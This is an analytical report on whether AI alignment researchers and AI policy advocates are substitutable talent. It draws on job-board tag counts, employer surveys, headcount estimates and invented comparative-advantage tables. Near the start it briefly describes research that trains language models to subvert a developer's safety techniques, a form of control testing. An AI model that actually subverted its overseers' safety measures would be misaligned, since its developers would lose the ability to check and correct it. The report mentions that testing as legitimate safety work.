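# Do technical alignment researchers and AI policy advocates come from the same talent pool?

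## What would it mean for the two groups to share a talent pool?

AI safety usually means work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing AI systems or from the systems acting against human interests. Technical researchers, mostly in machine learning, try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other work concerns what governments, companies and the public do about AI, and ranges from drafting rules to organizing protests.

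Whether the two groups draw on the same people matters to anyone who trains newcomers, funds jobs or is choosing a career. If a good machine-learning researcher would also make a good lobbyist, then moving researchers into lobbying would quickly fix a shortage of lobbyists, though it would set research back somewhat. If not, someone has to recruit lobbyists from elsewhere.

A talent pool is the set of people who could do a given job well after a stated amount of training. Allowing more training makes pools overlap more. A bright graduate could probably join almost any pool within ten years, but hardly anyone belongs to more than one if training is limited to two weeks.

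### Four kinds of work

Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, mostly through machine learning. For example, a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs experiments. A representative project is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well the models succeed.

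Technical governance is technical work that policies depend on, such as testing models, auditing companies, or checking what a cluster of chips is being used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) separates it from alignment by purpose: alignment researchers try to make the systems themselves safer, while people in technical governance give decision-makers the information and tools to govern them. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, was recruiting for this work in the summer of 2026. The job notice for a Technology Specialist (EU Careers, 2026) includes developing benchmarks, evaluating general-purpose models and helping to investigate suspected breaches of the Act. The office advertises for lawyers separately (*Legal Officer*, EU AI Office, 2026).

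Governance research is the study of which laws, institutions and company practices would reduce the risks. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours gives an example in *AI policy and strategy research*. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and later testified to Congress on how useful such controls might be.

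Advocacy means using lobbying, organizing or public communication to get decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was hiring for its communications team for 2026, after the team had spent a year launching and promoting a book. The new staff were to try ways of bringing the institute's ideas to new audiences.

People often use "policy" to cover technical governance, governance research and advocacy. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published work on hiring in the field, Zurek (2026) found the term applied to legal research, lobbying, compliance work inside AI companies and brokering cooperation between stakeholders. Whether an alignment researcher could do policy therefore depends on the job. A researcher who left Anthropic's alignment team to work on evaluations at the AI Office would still use many of the same tools,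 while one who joined MIRI's communications team would know the subject but have to learn how to do communications work.

Even technical governance differs from alignment research in the skills it needs. Reuel and colleagues match its open problems to suitable backgrounds, which include cryptography, cybersecurity, hardware engineering, software engineering and statistics as well as machine learning. Checking where a chip is located is a job for a hardware engineer or a cryptographer, who may never have trained a model. The work can also vary within a single programme. A fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team offered projects on monitoring chip production and one on the US president's legal powers to halt AI development, and it would be surprising if the same kind of person were best at both.

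### How many people do this work

The most detailed public count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in McAleese's 2022 estimate. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. His list was longer than in 2022, which may account for some of the growth.

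Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found both undercounting and overcounting. An academic pointed out that it counts staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses people elsewhere who do the same work under another name. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The academic expected the total to be too low overall. 80,000 Hours expected the same in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which estimated in February 2026 that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks but did not break that number down by type of work. Zurek looked for a reliable 2026 figure a couple of months later and didn't find one.

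For the question of talent pools the total matters less than where McAleese drew the line through it. His technical column includes 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all of which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A good part of that is technical governance. Move all hundred across and the totals roughly change places, to about 500 in technical research and 600 in the three kinds of policy work, of whom only 79 sit in organisations that he labels as advocacy. There are mistakes the other way too. He counts the European AI Office's 50 people as non-technical, although the office employs specialists to run model evaluations. (A more recent figure, from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, is in the headline.)

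Not everyone in the technical column works on alignment, either. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, argued that most of the field does less direct work, such as capability evaluations, risk assessment or policy. They used a narrow definition, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, and later conceded that their original title was needlessly provocative. A commenter who also counted work on aligning present-day models estimated "a few hundred people". That seems the better guess for alignment research in the ordinary sense, so a dozen experienced researchers leaving for policy would be a noticeable loss.

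### Interest, ability and competition

The claim that alignment researchers and AI policy advocates share a talent pool could mean that the same people are interested in both kinds of work, that the same people would be good at both, or that each group's recruiting leaves fewer people for the other. People often make these claims together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

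Interest is the easiest to observe and the least informative. A computer science student who worries about AI may apply for both research and policy placements but be good at only one kind of work, or neither. A survey of newcomers' interests therefore can't establish their aptitude.

Ability needs a different sort of evidence, ideally comparisons of work by people who have done both jobs. Employers' willingness to hire them is weaker evidence, because employers who can't find an experienced lobbyist may take a researcher as the best available candidate.

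How much the two groups compete for people depends on what each recruit would otherwise have done. If a think tank hires a machine-learning graduate whom every research programme has rejected, research loses almost nothing, even though the graduate had the interest and some of the ability. Such cases can't be rare, since Zurek reports that the research programmes reject nearly everyone who applies. If the think tank instead hires the head of an alignment team, research loses that person's own work and their supervision of several juniors. Competition could even be fierce where the pools barely overlap, if both groups want the few people who have both technical and political skill.

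### Which way, and when

Substitution means using a person from one line of work in another. Its measures are how well the person does the new job and what they give up by leaving the old one.

Moving between the two fields may be easier in one direction than in the other. A machine-learning researcher might learn to write a competent policy memo in some months, while a campaigner might need years of mathematics and programming before contributing to an alignment experiment. The researcher may lose this advantage if the policy job depends on knowing forty legislators and their staff, which could take as many years as the campaigner's technical training. Asking whether the pools overlap therefore means asking at least two questions about each pair of jobs: whether the first person could do the second job, and whether the second person could do the first.

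Career stage matters just as much, because a student has little to give up. Aaron Scher, whom MIRI lists among its technical governance researchers, took a degree in psychology in 2022, spent a year on retraining and field-building, and did alignment research through the MATS fellowship in 2023. He later managed four research teams in a part-time mentoring programme, then moved to governance, where he works on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. He had spent perhaps two years on alignment, and what he learned presumably still helps. He is one person, and he went to technical governance, which is the closest of the three kinds of policy work to alignment research. But someone with fifteen years of publications and a laboratory to run would have more to give up by making the same move.

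If the two groups share a talent pool, technical alignment research loses little at first when a student goes into AI policy advocacy instead. If that student would have become an outstanding researcher, the loss comes later, and nobody will be able to observe it.

### Comparative advantage, with invented numbers

In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if that other person is better at the task.

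In this example, a machine-learning researcher can produce 10 units of research or 4 of advocacy in a year. A campaigner can produce 1 unit of research or 8 of advocacy, and a policy analyst with technical training can produce 7 of either. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. We first assume that a unit of research and a unit of advocacy are worth the same.

| Person | Research | Advocacy | Research given up per unit of advocacy | Net gain from choosing advocacy, equal value | Net gain, advocacy worth three times as much |
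|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | −6 | +2 |
| Policy analyst | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +14 |
| Campaigner | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | +7 | +23 |

If a unit of research and a unit of advocacy are equally valuable, moving the researcher into advocacy gains 4 units of advocacy but loses 10 of research. The analyst could take either role. Moving the campaigner into research would be the worst choice, losing 8 units of advocacy for 1 of research. In this example, the researcher is a better substitute for the campaigner than the reverse, because the researcher is half as good an advocate as the campaigner, while the campaigner is only a tenth as good a researcher.

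If each unit of advocacy becomes worth three times as much, perhaps because a legislature is about to vote and hardly anyone is working on the bill, the researcher's 4 units of advocacy count for 12, which is 2 more than the 10 their research would have brought. Moving the analyst to advocacy gains 14, and moving the campaigner gains 23. An organisation that wants 8 units of advocacy can get them from one campaigner by giving up 1 unit of research, or from two researchers by giving up 20.

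Tripling the value of advocacy changes whether the researcher should move, but the campaigner should still move first. Whatever advocacy is worth, the researcher gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of advocacy, while the campaigner gives up an eighth of a unit. So even if policy matters more than research at the moment, it doesn't follow that researchers are the ones who should move into it.

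The multiplier comes from scarcity. Melchin's *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018) illustrated this with a biologist who has experience of activism and is choosing between research on meat replacements and campaigning against factory farms. Melchin argued that the biologist should campaign if there are researchers to spare and too few activists.

Among other things, the table leaves out the resources it takes to find campaigners, pay them and teach them the subject. A real campaigner was probably never going to do alignment research and would otherwise be campaigning about housing or the climate, so those resources are all AI safety gives up by hiring one. In the 8-unit case, two researchers would be the better choice only if those resources were worth more than 20 units of research. They might be, if campaigners who care about AI are very hard to find.

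They might also not come. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* points out that the reasoning only works among people who respond to one another's choices. In its example, research and outreach each have room for one person. Carlie could produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave could produce 1 or 4. They produce the most if Dave does research and Carlie does outreach, even though Dave is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at research. Together they then produce 8 units, compared with 6 if they swap jobs. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie does better to take the research job than to be a second, unneeded person in outreach. Like Carlie, a researcher who moves into advocacy because no campaigner has turned up may be right to do so.

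Two other complications weaken the case for moving the researcher. First, the first advocate on a bill probably achieves more than the third. If the researcher would be the third, and that position is worth a fifth less, the 12 units shrink to 9.6 and the gain disappears. Second, the two kinds of work may depend on each other. 80,000 Hours also tries a version that multiplies the results of research and outreach, so that either is worthless alone. For the three invented people, the best arrangement is then to keep the researcher in research and put the other two in advocacy, for 10 × 15 = 150. No multiplier on advocacy, however large, changes that ranking. Pure multiplication is too strict, since advocates can use existing research, but Reuel and colleagues observe that the tools for carrying out governance proposals are often missing. An advocate who wins a law requiring such a tool still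 needs somebody to build it.

Few people choosing a job could fill in their own row of the table, let alone anyone else's. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a 2022 post by someone who hires for the Centre for Effective Altruism, warns that applicants seldom know who else is available and recommends that they apply and let the employer compare. This helps only partly, because a think tank can compare its applicants with one another but knows much less about what a research team would have gained by hiring the person it chooses.

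## What skills do job advertisements ask for?

Job advertisements can show how often employers want technical and policy skills in the same person, but not how many people have both. Many people can drive and cook, for example, but few employers need both skills in one person.

The largest count of skills in AI safety job advertisements is Zurek's, which covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board gives each posting one or a few skill tags, and Zurek counted these tags, not the words of the advertisements. Research was the most common tag, at 43% of postings, followed by policy (24.4%) and software engineering (20.7%). Information security appeared on 18.7% of postings, outreach on 6.9% and legal on 1.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many postings have two or three tags.

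The tags only roughly match the kinds of work this report compares. *Jobs*, a list of openings up to early March 2026, uses much the same tags. It lists Anthropic's alignment science post under research and software engineering, and it lists both MIRI's technical governance researcher and a policy researcher at the AI Futures Project under research and policy. Advocacy has no tag of its own. A vice president for government affairs at the AI Policy Network, who would lobby the US Senate, is under policy and strategy, while a media relations officer at the campaign group Control AI is under outreach. So the 6.9% for outreach leaves out a good deal of lobbying, and the 24.4% for policy includes both researchers and lobbyists.

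### Which skills go together

If tags were assigned to postings at random, 43% of the 890 policy postings, or about 383, would also have the research tag. The actual number is 414. Policy and software engineering would appear together in about 185 postings by chance. Zurek gave no exact figure for that pair, and it isn't in Zurek's table of the most common combinations, where the lowest count is 104, for strategy and management. If the table has no gaps, policy and software engineering appear together in at most 104 postings.

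Some of the apparent gap between engineering and policy is an effect of the tagging. The postings average only 1.65 tags each, and a posting already tagged "policy" and "research" seldom gets a third tag. If no posting has more than three tags, the set contains between about 2,400 and 3,500 pairs, whereas the random calculation implies 4,200. A fairer benchmark for a typical pair is therefore 16% to 44% lower. The last column below makes a crude adjustment by applying that reduction equally to every pair.

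| Pair of tags | Postings with both | Expected at random | Expected, allowing for few tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 383 | 213–320 |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 | 182–273 |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 | 79–119 |
| Policy and software engineering | about 104 at most, if the table is complete | 185 | 103–154 |
| Legal and policy | 27 | 11 | 6–9 |

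The correction changes two findings. Research and policy appear together more often than they would by chance, perhaps much more often. The missing pair is also less striking, because chance alone might put it just below the cut-off.

A direct count is more persuasive. *Jobs* has about 660 listings, of which 109 are tagged policy and 165 software engineering. If the tags were independent, about 27 listings would have both, but only six do. Even if the shortage of tags halved the expected number, six would be well below it. Three of the six aren't AI openings (one is an invitation to get career advice, with every tag on the list). The other three are a research fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a general expression of interest at the research group Forethought, and another at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute for "Policy and Engineering", which could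 easily mean two different hires. The list also covers animal welfare and global health, where policy jobs involve even less programming. It probably shares many postings with the 80,000 Hours board, so this count is more a second look at similar data than an independent test.

So employers rarely advertise for a software engineer who also does policy, but they seem to want technical people in policy more often than that suggests. The same list gives the tags research and policy, but not engineering, to a "Senior Technologist" in the AI governance lab of the Center for Democracy and Technology and to a "Technical Policy Researcher" at the security company Irregular. A supervisory engineer's post in US export controls is tagged policy and management. In each case the employer apparently wants someone who understands the technology but won't spend the day writing software, and there is no tag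 for that. Security expertise is easier to see because it has its own tag. At least six openings combine it with policy, including one for a specialist in offensive cyber operations at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The research tag, by contrast, covers too much. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek warns that "research" in hiring posts can include legal and policy research. The 414 postings tagged with both research and policy may therefore include jobs for a legal scholar, an economist and a machine-learning researcher who studies how to verify treaties. Only the last is evidence that the two talent pools overlap, and the tags don't show how many of the 414 are of that kind.

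### Differences between employers

At non-profits, 76 of 440 postings are tagged with both research and policy, compared with 61 expected by chance. At the UK's AI Security Institute, 27 of 215 have both tags, compared with 46 expected. The scarcity of tags could explain much of that shortfall, but it should lower the count for every pair, and research and software engineering still appear together there more often than chance (45 against 39). The most likely explanation is that research at the institute mostly means running experiments on models, while research at a think tank often means writing about policy. If so, much of the overall overlap between research and policy comes from governance researchers, whose work involves both.

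The institute hires an unusually large number of technical people for a public body. Software engineering appears in 33% of its postings and policy in 39.1%, compared with 11.7% and about 75% at the other public institutions in Zurek's data. An alignment researcher who wants a government job close to their old work therefore has one large employer to apply to and few others, at least among the employers the board covers. The institute accounts for more than half of the public-sector postings, so figures for "government" as a whole mostly describe one British organisation.

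The policy tag is less common at AI companies, where it appears on 90 of 645 postings. Information security appears on almost half, software engineering on 39.2% and research on 37.1%. These shares depend partly on which jobs the board accepts. For example, at one point it listed only security roles and direct safety work from OpenAI, so it would have left out any lobbying jobs there.

Outreach appears in 21% of non-profits' postings and about 5% of other employers'. Non-profits have 12% of all postings in the data but more than a third of the outreach postings. They are therefore a good place for someone with a campaigning background to start looking, though most outreach postings are from other employers. Few of the outreach postings in *Jobs* also have the software engineering tag.

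One exception is CivAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, advertised in spring 2026, which is close to a job for someone from both pools. It involved building software demonstrations to teach policymakers and the public about AI risks, and its tags were software engineering, communication and research. But CivAI hires other people to do most of its explaining. In December 2025 it advertised four communications jobs, for social media, growth, general communications and storytelling, and none of them had an engineering or research tag.

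### Leadership

Zurek looked separately at 349 leadership posts, with titles containing words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director". The policy tag appears in 33.8% of them and the research tag in 8.6%, compared with about 23% and 47% of the remaining postings. Management is the most common tag for leadership posts, at 52.4%, and software engineering appears in only 2.9%.

The data are too limited to support Zurek's suggestion that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. Zurek partly concedes this by noting that many leaders may need technical knowledge that the tags don't record. Zurek also selected leadership jobs by searching for certain words in their titles, which left out jobs that involve leading technical people, such as "Research Manager" on Anthropic's interpretability team and "Technical Lead" for safety research at OpenAI. The low figure for research is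 partly a result of leaving such jobs out. Still, organisations looking for a director or chief do seem to ask for policy experience much more often than for a record of research, which gives policy professionals an advantage for those jobs.

### What a job board cannot show

80,000 Hours, a charity with views about which jobs do the most good, fills its board with publicly advertised vacancies that it considers promising, either for their direct effect or for the experience they offer. Its staff usually spend less than a minute assessing a role of a familiar type. They think the board may under-represent new organisations, jobs outside the US and UK, and large organisations with too many vacancies to review. Ministries and big technology companies fit the last description, and both employ a lot of policy staff. 80,000 Hours also cautions that the number of roles it lists in an area does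 not show how important it thinks the area is.

The more serious gap is probably that employers fill many positions without advertising them. Zurek expects senior and leadership jobs to be badly under-represented for this reason. The same is probably true of lobbying jobs, since an organisation that wants somebody who already knows a Senate committee's staff can contact the few qualified people directly. If that is common, the board leaves out the policy jobs that a machine-learning researcher would find hardest to do, and makes policy look more open to newcomers than it is. The effect on research is harder to guess, because well-known researchers also get jobs through people they know.

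The number of postings is also an unreliable measure of the number of jobs, because one advertisement may lead to five hires and an employer may advertise the same job three times. More than half of the 3,654 postings fall outside Zurek's employer categories, which leaves out many small companies. Advertisements also don't show who got the job. A think tank might ask for policy experience, fail to find it, and hire a physicist, or it might get forty applicants with the right background. The tags would be the same in both cases, and only employers can say which happened.

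### Privacy, where employers mix law and technology

Companies have hired people to apply legal rules to technical systems for much longer in data protection than in AI safety. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (*Who Governs Data in the AI Era*, 2026) collected US privacy job postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related title and described privacy duties, then searched the full text for skills, laws, degrees and certificates.

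Employers in the study often wanted legal and technical knowledge in the same role. The most common title was Privacy Counsel, with 59 postings, compared with 28 for Privacy Engineer. But when employers named a field of study, they mentioned science or computing (682 times) far more often than law or policy (119). Cloud technology came up in 599 postings. Employers mentioned the EU's data protection law 594 times, even though all the jobs were in the US.

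These totals cover the whole collection, so they are weaker evidence than a count of advertisements that ask for both kinds of knowledge. Yener and colleagues point out that a company may spread privacy duties over several roles, and that an employer may describe an ideal candidate who hardly exists. The technical requirements also seem fairly light. Python, the main programming language of machine learning, appears in 96 postings, or about 8%. Most of these employers want someone who can follow what the engineers are doing and tell them what the law requires. A lawyer could learn to do that in a reasonable time, but running an alignment experiment takes far more technical skill.

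The study still gives a reason to distrust the tags on the 80,000 Hours board. A posting there for a privacy lawyer who must understand encryption and cloud systems would probably have the tags "legal" and "policy" but no technical tag. Yener and colleagues found the mix of skills because they searched the full text. The same search on Zurek's 3,654 postings would probably find more demand for technical knowledge in AI policy than the tags suggest. It would also separate employers who want some understanding of machine learning from those who want hands-on experience. An alignment researcher has a large advantage only with the second group.

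Some companies are already giving AI governance to their privacy staff. AI comes up in 51% of the privacy postings, and 68 postings have "AI" in the title, including "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The obvious recruit for this kind of compliance work is a privacy lawyer who learns about AI. It is unclear how much AI governance work goes to such people, because Yener and colleagues searched for privacy titles and so missed companies that advertise AI governance as a separate job.

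## What do employers say they cannot find?

Employers in and around AI safety have reported shortages of both technical and policy staff since at least 2017. In recent studies, they mostly want experienced people.

### The early surveys

The first surveys covered effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* surveyed leaders of the movement's organisations in 2017. Of these leaders, 23 said the movement as a whole needed government and policy experts, and 14 said it needed machine-learning expertise.

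80,000 Hours repeated the survey with 37 leaders in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Each leader could name up to six types of talent that the movement would need over the next five years, and up to six that their own organisation would need. Policy experts again came first for the movement, with 23 votes, while machine-learning experts got 19 and public speakers and campaign leaders only 8. But just 7 leaders wanted policy experts for their own organisation, compared with 11 who wanted machine-learning experts. So most of the leaders who said the movement needed policy experts weren't looking to hire any themselves. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether they wanted these experts to join governments, work for outside organisations or found new ones.

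The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked the same question in 2019 and got much the same answers from 33 of the 56 people it invited. Many also said they lacked managers to train and supervise new staff, which more applicants would not solve.

By late 2018, 80,000 Hours had come to regret the phrase "talent gap". *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* argued that fields lack particular skills rather than talent in general. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understand the alignment problem separately from people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government jobs. It also pointed out that a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help. If many people had the skill, employers would have less trouble hiring.

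In 2023, Justen, Base and Li ran the first of these surveys to focus on AI safety, writing to 54 experts and getting 19 replies. They asked which groups respondents wanted to see more outreach to, allowing for how hard each group is to reach. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. This question differs from asking which jobs stay empty, since a respondent might leave out senior officials simply because they rarely answer emails.

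Justen and colleagues also compared the 11 respondents who worked on governance with the 11 who worked on technical problems (three did both). Both groups ranked information security experts at or near the top, put current policymakers in their top three or four, and rated doctoral students in machine learning highly. So respondents weren't simply asking for more people like themselves. With such small groups, though, one or two different answers could have changed the order.

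### Policy and leadership come out on top

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* is the survey most often cited as evidence that leadership and policy skills are important. Its 25 respondents, all attendees of a forum for leaders of effective altruism, rated how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media and public engagement also scored high. Many technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training came last at 3.0.

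This is weak evidence about whether AI safety has enough researchers. The question was about the whole movement, and on average the respondents wanted only 26.8% of its resources to go to AI. Rethink Priorities also warns that the organisers chose attendees with a focus on branding and funding, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. It isn't surprising that such a group valued media skills.

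In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed people who run AI safety organisations. The 38 who replied had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, according to *Survey results*. The charity published these findings in a newsletter, without saying how many people gave each answer. Machine-learning researchers are not on the list, which could mean that there are enough of them or that few of the 38 run research teams.

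The newsletter's advice is more useful than the ranking for judging how easily people can switch between research and policy. Several respondents thought a talented person, or someone with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship to get hired. 80,000 Hours excludes technical research jobs from that advice. For policy jobs, it recommends general policy experience but considers one to three years plenty. If that's right, a researcher who wants to move into policy has a few years of learning to do. A policy professional could join an AI policy organisation fairly quickly, but couldn't join an alignment team by the same route.

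### The MATS interviews

The fullest recent study comes from MATS, which runs a research fellowship of the same name. MATS wanted to learn how programmes like its own could better prepare people for jobs. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the study. They worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies, which MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts, so a complaint might come from two employers or from fifteen.

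Technical organisations told Teichman that they had many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend can't take on many more. They therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision. To avoid hiring mistakes, they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, and less on publications and interviews. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get the posts approved internally.

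Employers found "research taste" the hardest quality to hire for or teach. It means the ability to choose promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. The leading AI companies also need people to build safety measures into their products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. They usually give that work to experienced software engineers they already employ. Even a good alignment researcher from outside would have trouble getting one of those jobs, and a lobbyist would have almost no chance.

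Governance employers, by contrast, were short of people who knew policy and had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress's work differs from the executive branch's, what regulators can do or how policy gets made. The employers thought people learn much of this only on the job, for example in a government internship. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, get on with those who disagree with them and compromise. In their experience, these social skills separated the candidates who succeeded from good analysts who struggled.

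Of the survey findings, this one bears most directly on whether the two groups overlap. Governance employers probably noticed what technical candidates lack because some were seeking governance jobs, so there is at least some overlap in interest. The gap also seems possible to close. People can learn how Congress works, and MATS recommends placing them in congressional offices, think tanks or agencies instead of having them write policy projects on their own. But Teichman interviewed fewer governance employers than technical ones, and MATS doesn't say how many governance employers were interviewed. The finding matches what most people would expect, which makes it more believable, but a few interviewees might also have said it for that reason, without much evidence.

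It also conflicts a little with the newsletter from 80,000 Hours, which counts reading a lot and contributing to public consultations as policy experience. Teichman's interviewees said reading alone can't teach much of what matters. 80,000 Hours and the interviewees may have had different jobs in mind. Reading legislation can take a junior think tank analyst a long way, but it probably isn't enough for someone who has to persuade a hostile committee chair.

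The surplus researchers who might fill policy jobs are juniors whom technical teams have no time to supervise. They lack the government experience that governance employers want. Senior researchers may be better at dealing with officials, but they are the people technical teams most need to keep.

Automation may change what employers need. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners do. They expected judgment and work with people to become more valuable. If so, a junior researcher who moves into policy will give up less research than they would have a few years ago, but will still lack government experience.

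MATS had done 31 similar interviews in early 2024 for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), which sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments within an established line of research, "connectors" start new lines, and "amplifiers" manage projects and help others get results. Very small organisations and the safety teams at big AI companies wanted iterators most, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers.

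Research and policy work are closest in amplifier roles. By late 2025 employers increasingly wanted amplifiers to turn technical findings into action, particularly in governance. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. It added that many governance roles roughly fit the amplifier type, but that the people in them need technical knowledge, good judgment about organisations and the ability to explain ideas to officials. An alignment researcher has the technical knowledge but may or may not have the other two skills, and employers can't learn much about those from a record of good experiments.

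### More employers, similar answers

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, talked to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers mainly wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk, and that years of experience in AI safety were not essential. The organisations were small and couldn't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they looked for signs of commitment to their purpose, which employers call mission alignment.

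Employers in all three kinds of work wanted independent people, but they looked for different evidence of independence. BlueDot drew up composite profiles of the ideal recruits. The research lead has publications and is a recognised expert. The policy lead has worked directly with government and has contacts there, and the communications lead has a public profile and has managed large budgets. A research lead would have almost none of the qualifications for the communications job, but would be closer to the policy job, because that profile includes a record of turning complex technical research into memos and briefings. The profiles are illustrations, not any employer's actual requirements, and BlueDot ends the page by recommending its own free course, which it describes as a strong signal of motivation. But a course provider would have no obvious reason to exaggerate the differences between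 the jobs.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek's April 2026 review of the published evidence, found "close to zero" public information about what governance organisations currently need. The fullest public account was still a set of interviews from 2023. The review also cites unpublished data suggesting a strong need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. It agrees with MATS and BlueDot that senior researchers are scarce, but shouldn't count as a third independent finding because much of its evidence for this comes from them. Zurek gives a similar warning about the review's dependence on a few sources, MATS in particular.

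Two reports from the autumn of 2026 describe a shortage of candidates in technical governance, where one job can require both technical and policy knowledge. METR's chief executive told Business Insider that the non-profit, which tests advanced AI models, was having trouble hiring enough researchers even though it had raised money to pay them (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Competition for staff could get worse if Massachusetts passes a bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff auditors on that scale.

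Irwin quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who says very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about how a company governs itself. Frazier teaches some of these skills, so he has a stake in the subject, but METR's experience supports his claim. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that designs audit standards, thinks a concerted effort can overcome the problem. Two members of Congress are working on a bill that would let the government do some of the auditing while the independent organisations grow.

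How scarce qualified auditors seem depends partly on how firms design the jobs. If every auditor had to do everything, hardly anyone would qualify. But a firm could have engineers test the models and lawyers or accountants check whether the audited company has kept its promises. It would then recruit from two pools and need a few people who understand both sides.

### Why a shortage doesn't reveal a substitute

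Surveys of AI safety employers record what employers lack but seldom cover who else could do the job, so they usually can't show whether two shortages could be filled by the same people. A hospital short of nurses on two wards could use the same nurses on either, whereas a town short of nurses and electricians needs different people for each job. Managers would report two shortages in both cases.

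Suppose there are 60 research jobs and 60 policy jobs, and 100 people to fill them, 50 in each field. (The numbers are invented.) Consider two cases, one where everyone can do either job and one where no one can do both. An initial survey would find ten vacancies in each field in both cases, but attempts to fill them would have very different results.

| | Everyone can do both jobs | Nobody can do both jobs |
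|---|---|---|
| Vacancies at the start | 10 research, 10 policy | 10 research, 10 policy |
| After training 10 more researchers | 10 in total, on either side | 0 research, 10 policy |
| After moving 10 researchers into policy instead | 20 research, 0 policy | 20 research, 10 policy jobs still without a capable person |

Moving researchers into policy at least fills the policy jobs in the first version. In the second, it only damages research, even though a survey showing a severe shortage of policy people would have made it seem like a good idea.

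If spare technical researchers could do policy jobs and wanted them, employers should eventually hire them, so a surplus of researchers should not last alongside a shortage of policy people. The MATS interviews come close to describing that combination, with capable juniors waiting on the technical side and governance employers unable to find the people they want. This is some evidence against a single pool, at least for people without further training.

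Employers' difficulty finding policy staff isn't strong evidence that technical researchers lack the ability to do the work, because other things also stop people from moving. Zurek notes that people in US policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those in EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Some public jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A Canadian researcher living in London might be excellent at a US government job but unable to take it. Others may prefer research, or may never have thought of applying.

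### Questions that would separate the two explanations

Research teams and policy organisations could partly measure the overlap by comparing their application files, which would show how many people apply to both and how many reach the final round of both. The overlap among finalists matters more, because applying takes little effort and shows only interest. Zurek suggests that organisations share a database of promising candidates they have rejected, so that others can hire them. With the candidates' consent, the same database could show whether people who narrowly miss a research place do well when they apply for policy jobs.

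Records of people who moved between technical alignment research and policy advocacy would show what happens after hiring. To be useful, they would need to cover everyone who switched, how long they retrained, and whether they stayed. They would also need to include people who tried the new work and went back, since successful movers are easier to find and more likely to write about their experience. Even a large number of moves would not show how well people did in their new work.

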